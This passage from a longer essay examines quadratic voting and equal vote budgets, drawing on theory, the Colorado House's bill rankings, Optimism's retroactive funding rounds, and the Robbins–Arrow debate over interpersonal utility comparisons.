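This would be right if the budget only capped how much money voters could spend and nobody reached the cap. But credits have no use outside the vote, so voters have no reason to keep any. In the money version, a resident with $2 at stake buys a fiftieth as many votes as one with $100 at stake, because the first would rather keep the money, but in the credit version both spend their whole budget.

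Posner and Weyl's park example shows the difference within Georgescu and colleagues' model. There are two options, building the park and not building it, and everyone gets 100 credits. Each voter does best to cast seven votes for the preferred option and seven against the other, which uses 98 credits. The 11,000 opponents, who each have $2 at stake, cast 77,000 votes on each option, and the 10,000 supporters cast 70,000. The park loses, and would lose by the same proportion in a town a thousand times as large. When voters buy votes with money, the park wins 45 to one. The claim therefore fails for a single choice between two options, whatever the size of the group, and can hold only with further assumptions such as the one about S.

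Their other results don't depend on this claim. One is that, with or without a budget, a voter can sometimes gain by giving more votes to another option than to their favorite. If the favorite has no chance of winning, its supporters may do better to spend their votes on a second choice, and their ballots then don't show which option they like most.

### Sharing out the votes

Under a squared price, people can save credits by splitting votes among themselves. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes. Two people casting five each need 25 each, or 50 in all, and ten people casting one each need 10 in all. If four people split 100 credits evenly, they can cast 5 votes each, or 20 in all. Spreading a fixed number of credits evenly over n people multiplies the votes by the square root of n.

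When votes are bought with money, this gives like-minded people a reason to coordinate their purchases. If each of m people counts the whole group's benefit rather than only their own, each buys m times as many votes as before, and together they buy m² times what one person would. Georgescu and colleagues report Weyl's reply, from a 2017 paper, that a coalition has to be large to spoil the result, on the order of the square root of the electorate for a place like California. This fits the calculation above, since m² equals the N votes of everybody else when m is √N. For California's roughly 39 million people, that is about 6,200. Weyl doubts that so many people could coordinate, since each would be tempted to buy fewer votes and still get the benefit.

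The reply is weaker when the two sides have nearly equal stakes, because the gap between them is then typically only about √N votes of the usual size. In California, a coalition of about 80 people could match that gap, at least until other voters reacted.

Equal credits limit buying clubs much more strictly. Members cannot spend credits they do not have, so 6,200 Californians with 100 credits each can cast at most 62,000 votes on a proposal, however well they coordinate. They can still trade votes across issues. Suppose nine people each care about a single, different proposal. Acting alone, each puts 100 credits on their own proposal, which gets 10 votes. If they agree to support all nine equally, each person casts about 3.3 votes on each proposal, and each proposal gets 30. If each credit counted as one vote, the pact would achieve nothing, because each proposal would get 100 votes with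 or without it. With the pact, nine people who each care about one proposal cast the same ballots as people who care about all nine equally.

Opponents can trade too. In an example from Georgescu and colleagues, five voters cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on the same option, with negative numbers for votes against. The net total is 3, and the votes cost 157. If the voters agree to cancel opposing votes, two of them cast 2 and 1 votes and the rest cast none. The total is still 3, but the cost falls to 5 and nobody pays more than before. With credits, the five can spend what they saved on other options.

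These pacts all depend on trust. Once the others have voted, a member of the group of nine does best to put all 100 credits on their own proposal. Georgescu and colleagues therefore recommend strict secrecy, so that nobody can prove how they voted. Secrecy works against deals between strangers, but perhaps less well against deals within congregations or unions whose members already trust one another.

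### One person with many wallets

A voter who can pose as several people doesn't need partners they can trust. Organisations that run software on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can join under a made-up name, often let holders of a digital token vote on how to spend shared funds. Normally each token carries one vote, which gives large holders control. Some designers have suggested giving each account the square root of its balance in votes, so that 10,000 tokens bring 100 votes. But anyone can divide their tokens among several accounts, known as wallets.

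*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) shows that the small fee for opening and using a wallet does not stop people from splitting their tokens, although designers hoped it would. If each wallet costs c tokens in fees and then holds w tokens, an attacker with a tokens can fill a/(w + c) wallets and cast √w votes from each. The total is largest when w = c, so the attacker should leave as much in each wallet as it cost to use it. This gives a/(2√c) votes, so higher fees reduce the number of votes per token, but the total stays proportional to a rather than to √a. With a fee of one token, 10,000 tokens bring about 100 votes in one wallet, but 5,000 votes when split among 5,000 wallets that each hold one token after the fee.

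Bennett and colleagues analysed the ten most recent completed votes in each of five such organisations and calculated that splitting would multiply an attacker's votes by 1,172 to 4,039. At Uniswap, one of the five, an attacker could have won a vote over $300 million for about $75,000. An honest holder with the same money in a single wallet would have had less than half a percent of the votes needed.

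With a vote budget, somebody has to check who the voters are. A fixed roster, such as the members of a legislature or an electoral register, solves this problem. Without one, a large vote total might reflect strong feeling, many voters, or one person voting from many wallets.

### Tiny chances and round numbers

The money theorem also assumes that voters do arithmetic that hardly anybody would do. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, return to their voter with $10,000 at stake and a one-in-a-million chance of changing the result. Under quadratic voting, she should buy 0.005 votes for $0.000025. They imagine her queuing to vote out of civic duty and then charging that amount to a credit card. They expect most people to do something like buy one vote for a dollar, which is 200 times the optimal number.

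It wouldn't take many such people to decide the result. If a quarter of a million out of a million voters each buy one vote, regardless of how much they care, the chance of a tie is so small that a voter who calculates how many votes to buy gets only 0.04 with $10,000 at stake and 0.4 with $100,000. The votes of people who round up to one far outnumber the calculated votes, so the outcome is much like that of one person, one vote. Groups could make a bigger difference. A religious leader who persuades followers to spend $10 gets 3.2 votes from each of them, and Kaplow and Kominers doubt that followers who already volunteer and donate would cheat on such a request. Weyl disagrees, expecting members of large coalitions to defect.

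Kaplow and Kominers also ask who would vote at all. Under this rule, the benefit of voting grows with the square of how much a person cares. If people weighed only the trouble of voting against their chance of changing the result, their probability of turning out would grow the same way. The number of votes they cast would rise in proportion to how much they care. Someone who cares twice as much would then be four times as likely to vote and would cast twice as many votes, and so would count eight times as much on average. They don't think elections work this way, since almost nobody would turn out. People vote from duty or habit, and it then matters whether those who stay at home have different preferences from those who vote.

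Equal credits solve the problem of the micro-payment, since voters spend the whole budget however small p is. Differences in p between decisions still matter, and they can be large in real elections. Kaplow and Kominers cite a study of past American elections in which the chance of casting the deciding vote was about one in 89,000 for the House of Representatives and one in 15,000 for state legislatures. In the 2008 presidential election it was about one in ten million in a handful of states and less than one in a billion in several others.

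Suppose a voter in one of those safest states has 100 credits to spend on the presidency and a typical state legislative race, and cares a thousand times as much about the presidency. The best ballot still gives the legislative race more than 60 times as many votes as the presidency. Probably very few people would fill in a ballot like that, and anyone reading it would conclude that the voter hardly cared who became president.

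Long ballots create another problem. Kaplow and Kominers imagine a ballot with a few absurd proposals among many serious ones. If everyone assumes the absurd ones will fail and saves their votes, a small, determined group might pass one. If everyone guards against this, they use up their budgets defeating absurd proposals and have little left for the decisions they care about. Either way, whoever writes the ballot gains power by adding to it, much as the president could use decoy nominees in the Senate simulations. Kaplow and Kominers were writing about voters who pay money but keep to a rough mental budget, and the problem is worse when the budget is a hard limit.

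### Ranking bills in Colorado

In the spring of 2019, the Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives faced a long ballot of this kind. More than 100 bills needed funding, at a total cost of more than $120 million, and the legislature had set aside $40 million. According to The Colorado Sun (2019), party leaders usually decided which bills to fund by bargaining. The year before, Chris Hansen, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, had given each Democrat 15 votes for the 15 bills they most wanted to fund. That produced a "big blob" of bills with about the same number of votes, because members could show which bills they supported but not how much.

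In 2019 Hansen, advised by Weyl, tried quadratic voting with credits. Members voted anonymously on a computer, which worked out the squares for them.

The vote produced a clear ranking, with Senate Bill 85, on the pay gap between men and women, in first place. Health care took five of the top ten places, and the top twenty included several bills on climate change, criminal justice and the cost of living. A Republican bill on help with housing, which had no strong Democratic advocate, dropped out of contention. Hansen said that they had got "a better signal with less noise", and that members had given their own bills some extra votes but not all their votes. He conceded that many of the bills would have received money under any procedure.

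Two of the session's most significant proposals, to ask voters to legalise sports betting and to end taxpayer refunds permanently, received fewer votes than many others. Hansen's explanation was that his colleagues had realised they shouldn't waste votes on bills that were going to be funded wherever they ranked. If he was right, members were following the formula, multiplying how much they cared by the chance that their votes would make a difference. A vote could change the outcome only for a bill near the point where the money ran out, so the ranking would have understated support for the safest bills. But Hansen could not see individual ballots, and members may simply have cared less about those two proposals than party leaders did.

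Leaders funded some bills that had ranked low, including an overhaul of sales tax collection, and by trimming costs they found money for more than 40 bills. State Senate Democrats had also considered quadratic voting, but they worried about computer glitches and ranked their favorite bills instead. Rachel Zenzinger, who ran the Senate process, thought ranking had led to a similar outcome more simply. Nobody can check this, because the two chambers had different members and never voted by the same method on the same bills.

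RadicalxChange, the foundation that Weyl had helped launch and that supplied the software, describes the legislature's later polls in *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*. Democrats in both chambers used quadratic voting in 2021, when they had $50 million for more than 80 bills, and again in 2022 and 2023. Senate Republicans joined in 2022. The results were anonymous and not binding.

Secrecy protects a quadratic vote against deals, but in Colorado it became the system's main political weakness. In KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023), the Senate president, Steve Fenberg, called the survey "just one data point" and saw no accountability problem. Kerry Donovan, a former senator, worried that the results could decide which bills survived. A Denver court ruled the system illegal in January 2024, according to Goodland's *The votes are in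 and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*, and the Democrats replaced it that spring. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* draws "a crucial lesson in transparency" from the experience. Legislators owe the public an account of their votes, but publishing it would also let legislators who trade votes check that their partners kept the deal.

The 2019 vote had another weakness that a public ballot would not have fixed. Most of the bills that House members chose had started in the House, and the Sun suggests that members may not have known many of the Senate's proposals. A member who cast no votes for a Senate bill may have thought it unimportant, thought it safe without their votes, or never read it.

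## Optimism's funding rounds: voters who know little about most options

Colorado's House Democrats had about 100 bills to judge, and some members may never have read the Senate's bills. Voters in the funding rounds of Optimism, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, had more options to judge. In late 2023, 145 of them had a month to divide 30 million OP, a token that trades for money, among 643 projects. Each token was worth about $1.60 in late 2024, based on figures in *Securing Retro Funding Against Malicious Behavior*, a report by GovXS, a research group that evaluated the rounds.

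Optimism pays projects retroactively, for good they have already done. The idea, according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, is that people agree more easily about what was useful than about what will be. In the third round, the voters, called badgeholders, had to judge how much each project had benefited Optimism, not how much they liked it, according to Optimism's review of the round, *RetroPGF 3* (Cuesta Cañada, 2024). A badgeholder's ballot therefore depends on what she knows, and she can be wrong about what a project achieved, whereas a Californian who put her bonus vote on immigration could hardly be wrong about how much she cared.

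### How the rules changed

| Round | Voters | What they voted on | How ballots became payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | 24 | Projects | Quadratic voting |
| 2 | At least 70 | 195 projects | Mean of the votes |
| 3 (2023) | 145 | 643 projects | Median of the votes, for projects with at least 17 |
| 4 (2024) | 108 | 16 measures of activity | Median, with a cap of 500,000 OP per project |
| 5 (2024) | 111 | One category of 20 to 30 projects each | Median within each category |

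Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, noted in *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) that every major winner was a technology project, although other kinds were eligible. He thought this was partly because of who had been chosen to vote.

Round 2 used the mean, so a project lost money whenever a badgeholder left it off the ballot. Round 3 switched to the median of the votes a project actually received. One badgeholder welcomed the change because it would make the result harder for a small group to sway and let people stick to their own field without penalising projects they skipped. Each badgeholder had 30 million tokens, with at most 5 million for any one project. A project needed 17 votes and a median above 1,500 tokens to receive funding, and 142 of the 643 projects did not qualify.

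Optimism thought the Round 3 payments were too even. A recipient in the top 1 percent got only about six times as much as the median recipient. Voters were also exhausted. So in Round 4, voters weighted measures such as the transaction fees a project generated, instead of judging projects, and a computer worked out the payments. According to Optimism's *Retro Funding 4*, voting took an average of 2 hours, down from 16 in Round 3, and the payments became much less even. But voters missed the "human touch", and some thought that others could choose their weights by working backwards from the projects they wanted to reward.

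Carl Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)* reports that in a survey before that round's vote, 39 percent of the badgeholders who responded preferred to reward the quality of the network's activity and 16 percent its growth. On the ballots, growth measures got 41 percent of the weight and quality measures 9 percent. Cervone, whose analytics group built the measures, points out that only 38 people answered the survey and that some may have changed their minds. The quality measures on offer were also weak, so people who cared about quality may have had no good way to vote for it.

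Round 5 returned to voting on projects, in smaller groups. By Season 7, according to Goverland, voters were choosing among three formulas for paying projects. Optimism has since suspended the programme for at least 12 months while it reconsiders the programme's place in the company's strategy, according to Optimism's *Guide to Season 9*.

### Blanks, zeros and small amounts

Suppose nine badgeholders vote on a programming tool. Three know it well and give it 90 tokens each, while the other six have never heard of it.

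| What the other six do | Mean of all nine ballots | Median of the votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it blank | 30 | 90 |
| Give it 10 tokens each | 37 | 10 |
| Give it 0 tokens each | 30 | 0 |

Under the mean, a blank has the same effect as a zero, so a tool that six people never looked at gets the same score as one that six people examined and thought worthless. The median separates the two cases, but if the six people each give the tool a well-meant 10 tokens instead of leaving it blank, its score falls from 90 to 10.

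Cervone (2024), in *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box*, analysed all 21,813 votes in Optimism's Round 3 and found that the average badgeholder had voted on about 200 projects. Nearly a third of the votes were for between 1,500 and 25,000 tokens. Modular Crypto received 50 votes, 18 of them above 25,000, but 31 small votes and a zero lowered its median. Aestus Relay received only 22 votes but had a high median because few people had given it small amounts. Cervone concluded that voters who liked a lot of projects had reduced the funding of the ones they loved.

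Explicit zeros were rare but could substantially lower a project's median. Immunefi received 52 votes, including six zeros, and its median was 130,000 tokens. With one fewer zero, the median would have been 165,000. There were 788 zeros in all. GovXS's *Impact=Profit* (2024) counts 109 voters in the Round 3 data, which makes about 70,000 combinations of voter and project. More than two-thirds of these were blank, roughly 60 for every zero.

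Cuesta Cañada reports that some badgeholders voted only for projects they knew and thought well of, so a blank could mean either that the voter didn't know the project or that they disliked it. A vote did not necessarily mean that someone had looked closely. Some voters described their own approach as "spray and pray", and the median badgeholder spent 16 hours on the whole round, which is under five minutes for each of 200 projects. *Rev's RPGF3 Retro*, written by a badgeholder, estimates that each project took 4 to 30 minutes to review, so reviewing all 643 would have taken between 43 and 320 hours.

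The quorum gave even a careful voter a reason to leave a project blank. Suppose a project has 16 votes with a median of 60,000 tokens, and one more badgeholder thinks it deserves 2,000. If she votes, the project reaches the 17-vote quorum and gets close to 60,000. If she doesn't, it gets nothing, which is much closer to 2,000.

### What the experts did differently

For Round 5, which covered highly technical software, Optimism used people's records on the coding site GitHub to classify 56 of the 111 voters as experts. Each voter rated the projects in one category. In *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)*, Cervone found that 80 percent of voters gave something to every project in their category, and that payments were the most even of all five rounds. Experts cast 17 of the 22 most uneven ballots, while non-experts cast 21 of the 36 most even ones. If only the experts had voted, go-ethereum,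 a program that many computers use to run Ethereum, would have received 146,000 OP more than if only the non-experts had. According to *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, voters who later saw both sets of payments preferred the experts' choices.

It makes sense for a voter who cannot tell 25 projects apart to give them all the same amount. That ballot is identical to one from an expert who has studied all 25 and thinks they are equally valuable. Flat ballots also reward applicants who split their work into several applications. Upnode received 62,000 OP in Round 3 and 285,000 OP in Round 5, when it submitted three applications.

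Cuesta Cañada points out that people who know a field well usually work in it and have ties to some of the applicants. Identifying experts by their GitHub records probably selects such people, so some of the experts' strong opinions may reflect loyalty as well as knowledge.

### When a voter should stay out

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla must decide whether a project deserves funding, and all three want the right answer. Yes and no are equally likely to be right. Anna judges such things correctly 90 percent of the time, Ben and Carla 60 percent, and their mistakes are independent. If they follow Anna, they are right 90 percent of the time. If they take a majority vote, they are right 79.2 percent of the time, which is the sum of the chances that all three are right (32.4 percent), that only Ben or only Carla is wrong (43.2 percent), and that only Anna is wrong (3.6 percent).

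Now suppose Carla stays at home and a coin toss settles ties. Ben's vote matters only when he disagrees with Anna, and in those cases Anna is right six times out of seven. His vote then replaces her judgement with a coin toss, which lowers the chance of a correct result from 90 to 75 percent. Ben does best to abstain, even though voting takes him no effort and his opinion is better than a guess. Feddersen and Pesendorfer named this problem the swing voter's curse in 1996.

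But if Carla does vote, Ben should too, because the group is right 79 percent of the time with him and 75 percent without him. Ben and Carla can each be right to vote if the other does, although everyone would be better off if both abstained. Poorly informed voters may need an agreement to abstain or a rule that keeps them from voting.

A poorly informed voter may even do best to vote against her own opinion. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, 2025) describes this as a feature of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, in which some voters are partisans who always vote the same way. Suppose Carla knows nothing about a project but leans slightly towards yes, and Ben always votes yes. If Carla votes no, she cancels Ben's vote and leaves the decision to Anna. Anyone reading Carla's ballot would think she opposed the project.

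### Weighting votes by accuracy

Abstaining gives a voter zero weight, which is more drastic than necessary. Before anyone speaks, the odds that the project deserves funding are even. If Anna says yes, they rise to 9 to 1, because she is right nine times for every time she is wrong. A yes from Ben or Carla multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5. If both disagree with Anna, the odds in her favor fall to 4 to 1, so the group should still follow her.

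Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. The best rule therefore gives a voter with accuracy p a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

This is 2.20 for Anna and 0.41 each for Ben and Carla, so Anna's vote should count about 5.4 times as much as either of theirs, and it would take six people like Ben to outweigh her. Her vote should outweigh Ben's and Carla's combined whenever her accuracy is above about 69 percent. Someone who is right half the time should get no weight.

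This doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels. If everyone wants the same outcome, a voter with a fixed budget of votes should spend more of it on the decisions she understands. The number of votes she gives a project may then reflect how much she knows about it.

### Does the price of votes favor the informed?

Benhaim and colleagues study whether buying votes with money gives people suitable voting weights. According to their abstract, quadratic prices can do worse under uncertainty than a price of one dollar per vote, because the rising price discourages well-informed voters from buying enough votes.

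The online supplement shows how this happens. Suppose a correct decision is worth $10 each to Anna and Ben, people can buy only whole votes, and a tie goes to the wrong option. If Ben buys one vote and Anna buys none, the decision is right 60 percent of the time. If Anna buys two votes, she outvotes Ben and the accuracy rises to 90 percent, which is worth $3 to her. At the one-for-one price of a dollar per vote, she would pay $2, so she buys them. At quadratic prices she would pay $4, so she buys none and Ben still decides alone. Both prices also allow an equilibrium in which Anna buys the only vote. In this game and a version with three voters, any equilibrium in which a less informed person decides alone under the one-for-one price also exists under the quadratic price, but not always the reverse.

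The result depends on how ties work. Benhaim and colleagues claim that it holds when a fair coin settles them, but their conditions for the two-person game imply otherwise. With a coin toss, Anna can buy a single vote for $1 and force a tie with Ben. That raises accuracy from 60 to 75 percent, which is worth $1.50 to her. One vote costs the same under both prices, and whenever two votes for $2 are worth buying for Anna, so is one for $1. Both prices therefore have the same equilibria. The equilibria still differ when ties tend to go to the wrong option.

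The supplement shows that with three equally accurate voters, neither price does better than giving everyone one vote. According to the abstract, the best rule depends in general on how stakes and information are distributed.

Voters who get free credits have no reason to hold back, but the rule for turning credits into votes still limits how much weight they can gain by concentrating them. Suppose there are ten decisions and everyone has 100 credits. Anna understands one of the decisions and puts all her credits on it, while Ben spreads his evenly. On that decision, she outweighs him by 100 to 10 with one-for-one votes and by 10 to 3.2 with quadratic votes. The best ratio is 5.4 to 1, so one-for-one votes give her too much influence and quadratic votes too little.

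### Real and simulated ballots

*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025), by Briman, Talmon and two colleagues, who together make up GovXS, compares Optimism's own rules as ways of dividing a pot of funding. It tests the rules of Rounds 1 to 4 against an alternative called Majoritarian Phantoms.

When each project's share is the mean of the votes, a voter can gain by exaggerating. For example, suppose one voter wants to split the money 75 to 25 between two projects and another wants to give it all to the second. The mean is 37.5 to 62.5. If the first voter claims to want everything for the first project, the result is 50 to 50, which is closer to what she wants. Medians resist exaggeration better, because moving an extreme vote further out does not change the median. But the medians of many projects rarely add up to the whole pot, so the organisers have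 to scale them, which lets voters gain by misreporting again. Majoritarian Phantoms avoids scaling by adding artificial votes to each project and adjusting them until the medians add up to the pot. No single voter can then bring the allocation closer to her own by misreporting, if closeness is measured by adding up the differences across all projects.

The real data came from Round 4, which the study describes as having 108 voters, 229 projects and 8 million tokens, although Optimism's own review gives 10 million tokens. The researchers also generated an artificial ballot for each voter by mixing equal parts of a shared "base" ballot and random noise.

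On the Round 4 data, Majoritarian Phantoms did best on every test of manipulation. Under it, a briber had to shift more tokens to raise a project's funding, random changes to ballots moved the result less, and a single voter had less influence. It also gives the smallest possible total distance between the payments and the voters' ballots. On the artificial ballots, quadratic voting and the mean came closest to the base ballot, which stood for the truth. Majoritarian Phantoms came third, and its advantage over the median rules was often too small to be statistically significant.

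The next table shows how much of the pot one voter could steer to a favorite project by putting 90 to 99 percent of her tokens on it. The figures are from GovXS and cover the four original rules, in simulations with 40 artificial voters and 63 projects.

| Rule | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting (Round 1) | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Mean (Round 2) | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Median with quorum (Round 3) | 3.0% | 6.3% |
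| Median with cap (Round 4) | 2.5% | 4.7% |

In the same kind of simulation, changing one vote at random changed the result about twice as much under the mean as under quadratic voting. With the real Round 4 ballots, one voter who knew how everyone else would vote could have steered more than 1.47 million OP under the Round 3 rule, but the cap limited this to 500,000 OP. Persuading 10 of the 108 voters to abstain could have raised one project's funding by 30 percent.

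Neither kind of data includes voters who hadn't looked at a project, which was the problem in Round 3. Nobody voted on projects in Round 4, so the researchers calculated each voter's "vote" for a project from the weights she gave the measures. The artificial voters all have a noisy opinion about every project. We can therefore learn little from these tests about which rule works best when voters are ignorant of many projects. GovXS also found that voters agreed more in Round 4 than in Round 3 on 39 projects funded in both, and took this as progress towards the truth. But people who choose from the same 16 measures will tend to agree whether or not the measures are any good.

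### Copied allocations

If voters make mistakes independently, many less informed voters can together be as accurate as an expert. A majority vote among about 40 people like Ben, each right 60 percent of the time, is right as often as Anna. If all 40 copy one member of the group, the vote is right only 60 percent of the time.

In Round 3, badgeholders could publish Lists, which were recommended allocations that others could copy for projects outside their own field. Copying a List by someone like Anna would have been a sensible way to give her more weight, but anyone with a badge could write one. Cuesta Cañada found that most of the 20 most-used Lists gave no clear rationale, and that a handful of authors had abused Lists to promote their own projects. According to *Retro Citizen Rewards*, Optimism later divided 40,000 OP among badgeholders who had written popular Lists, awarding points based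 on how much each List was used and liked.

It is unclear how much voters copied from Lists. A contributor to the *RetroPGF Round 3 Feedback Thread* said that some badgeholders relied on Lists alone, and Rev assumed that most used them for part of their ballots. LauNaMu, who wrote the round's guide to evaluating projects, checked her own figures against Lists by experts she trusted (*LauNaMu's RetroPGF3 voting methodology*). Another voter used Lists to discover projects but ignored the amounts. The published votes show what each project received but not who gave it, so they can't be used to measure copying.

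Applicants could also see how many votes they had. In the same thread, one recalled that with seven days left only 5 percent of projects had reached the quorum. In a small informal poll, badgeholders had received an average of more than 15 private messages from applicants, and some called the round a popularity contest. Well-known projects had higher medians, but this is weak evidence of copying, since good projects also become well known. Late votes may not show copying either. One badgeholder thought many people had been working in spreadsheets until the last days. The complaint about popularity also came up at Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, where Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight organizers of funding rounds for *Fair Decisions through Plurality*. Six said the system favored the most popular projects, and one explained that donors lacked time to read the descriptions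 and chose names they could recall.

Ballots were public in Round 4. Two badgeholders who explained their votes in a forum thread on *Retro Funding 4* each gave 50 percent to transaction fees and 25 percent to total transactions. One may have copied the other, or both may have liked round numbers and an obvious measure. A voter named Joan wrote in *Joan's RPGF4 Reflections* that secrecy in Round 3 had helped her stay neutral when she might have felt pressured. She later reported that the organisers told experts not to interact with non-experts for Round 5, so the non-experts' flat ballots were probably their own.

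## Can vote totals be read as sums of utility?

Suppose a town had none of the difficulties described so far. Its voters know the issues, fill in their own ballots, ignore which contests look close, and each divide 100 points among the decisions in proportion to how much they care. Even then, the points for a decision would add up to its total benefit only if a point stood for the same amount of benefit on every ballot.

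Ann and Bob, for example, disagree about a school and a park. Winning either issue is worth 100 to Ann, while winning is worth 10 to Bob on the school and 2 on the park. If both are honest, Ann gives each issue 50 points, and Bob gives 83 to the school and 17 to the park. Bob wins the school by 83 to 50, and Ann wins the park by 50 to 17. With 100 quadratic credits the winners are the same, because Ann casts about 7.1 votes on each issue and Bob casts about 9.8 on the school and 2 on the park.

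Ann has ten times as much at stake in the school as Bob only if her 100 and his 10 are in the same units. If they are, Bob's victory on the school issue looks like a mistake. In the laboratory the units would be the same, because the experimenters set the stakes in money. If the numbers stand for satisfaction, comparing them requires measuring Ann's and Bob's satisfaction on one scale, and many welfare economists have denied that this is possible.

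### Robbins and the missing test

The economist Lionel Robbins set out this view in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), where he attacked a popular argument for redistribution. According to that argument, the more people have of something, the less they value a little more of it, so an extra pound should mean less to a rich person than to a poor one. Moving money from rich to poor would then increase total satisfaction, provided it did not reduce production. Robbins replied that this principle of diminishing value applies only to one person's valuations. It implies that Ann values a second loaf less than her first, but we can't infer from it whether she values that loaf less than Bob does.

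Robbins compared two disagreements. If two observers dispute whether A prefers one good to another at given prices, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. If they dispute whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking will not help, because A and B may each claim to be the more satisfied. Testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". He concluded, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people."

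Robbins knew that people make such comparisons every day. In Western democracies, he wrote, public finance assumes that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. He thought this was a convention that nobody could prove. If a visitor from another civilisation claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an "inferior" caste, we could call him hateful, but we could not refute him. In a footnote, Robbins added that it filled him with indignation to be told he was as capable of satisfaction as his neighbor, though he agreed that the assumption was convenient and believed that societies built on any other were unstable.

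So Robbins accepted making the comparison but objected to presenting it as science. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 comment, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender" and described his own attitude to politics as a provisional utilitarianism that counts each person as one. Even the Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet that wants these comparisons banned from welfare economics, acknowledges that Robbins did not dismiss them as meaningless in that comment. Other economists went further in practice. According to *Values in Economic Science*, one of the central innovations of the New Welfare Economics, which began in 1939, was to do without comparisons between people altogether.

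### Why Arrow left intensity out

Robbins was writing about incomes, and Kenneth Arrow brought the same doubt to voting. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow observed that people in a capitalist democracy make social choices either by voting or through the market, and he asked whether any method could combine everyone's preferences into a consistent ranking for society. In his 1951 book, he took the view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" and that even a measure of one person's utility would have no meaning that mattered for judging welfare. He reasoned, much as Robbins had, that a theory should rely only on differences somebody can observe, and that no choice Ann or Bob makes reveals whose satisfaction is greater.

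Arrow built this view into one of his conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that society's ranking of two options may depend only on how each person ranks those two. His theorem covers rules that meet this condition, accept any combination of individual rankings, always produce a consistent ranking for society and follow unanimous preferences. With three or more options, any such rule makes one person a dictator. Two yes-or-no decisions produce four possible outcomes, so the theorem applies to Ann and Bob's ballot.

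Vote budgets avoid dictatorship by breaking the independence condition. Suppose Bob's stake in the park rises from 2 to 20, and nothing else changes. He now gives 33 points to the school and 67 to the park, so the school now goes to Ann by 50 to 33, although neither of them has changed their mind about it. Arrow treats this as a defect, but the designers of vote budgets intend the rule to work this way, since the points Bob gives to the park are a sign of how little the school matters to him.

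*Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) points out that economists could argue indefinitely about whether only choices should count as evidence. They might also accept answers about hypothetical prizes, how often people choose something, what people say about their feelings, or brain measurements.

### What gambles can measure

Arrow objected both to measuring the strength of one person's preferences and to comparing that strength between people. The first objection has had a good answer since the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure it from the person's choices between lotteries.

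Bob can either have his way on the school for certain and lose the park, or take a lottery that gives him both with probability p and neither otherwise. With stakes of 10 on the school and 2 on the park, he prefers the lottery when p is above 10/12, or 83 percent, and is indifferent at that value. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, explains that the gain from adding the park, divided by the gain from having the school, equals (1 − p)/p. For Bob that is one fifth, so the park matters a fifth as much to him as the school. Ann is indifferent at 50 percent, so both issues matter equally to her. An honest points ballot would therefore record the same figures as the lotteries, 83 for Bob and 50 for Ann.

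The method assumes that Bob's choices between lotteries are consistent and that he chooses as if he were maximising his expected well-being, an assumption the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. If Bob dislikes risk, he may refuse the lottery until p reaches 90 percent. We would then conclude that the park matters a ninth as much to him as the school, although part of the difference is caution. Under these assumptions, we can measure the strength of one person's preferences.

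The measurement has no fixed unit, however. If an observer multiplied Bob's stakes by 20, to get 200 and 40, Bob would still be indifferent at 83 percent and would make every other choice the same way, so his behavior favors neither pair of numbers. But he has twice as much at stake in the school as Ann if we use the larger pair, and a tenth as much if we use the smaller. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* argues more generally that choices do not determine whose preference is stronger. It also separates comparisons of levels (is Bob better off than Ann?) from comparisons of differences (would Bob gain more from the school than Ann would lose?). A utilitarian who counts votes needs only comparisons of differences, but choices between lotteries don't provide those either.

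Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if a rule may use each person's cardinal utilities but may not compare them between people. In a survey chapter on social choice, Blackorby and Bossert conclude that the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem is to allow richer information about well-being, including comparisons between people.

### The exchange rate in an equal budget

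To decide whether Ann or Bob has more at stake in the school, we need to know how many units of Ann's well-being equal one unit of Bob's. The next table applies three possible exchange rates.

| Value of one of Bob's units, in Ann's units | School: Ann's stake and Bob's | Park: Ann's stake and Bob's | Who has more at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 10 | 100 and 2 | Ann on both |
| 16.7 | 100 and 167 | 100 and 33 | Bob on the school, Ann on the park |
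| 60 | 100 and 600 | 100 and 120 | Bob on both |

Bob's honest ballot is the same in all three rows. The vote gives Bob the school and Ann the park, which maximises total well-being if the exchange rate is between 10 and 50. Below 10, Ann should win both issues, and above 50, Bob should. When two people have equal budgets and are opposed on two issues, neither can win both, whatever their stakes.

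Anyone who reads the points as amounts of well-being is in effect using the middle row. With equal budgets, that reading assumes every voter's stakes have the same total, and at a rate of 16.7, Ann's and Bob's stakes each add up to 200. Quadratic credits set a slightly different rate, 13.9, because they equalize the sums of squared stakes instead.

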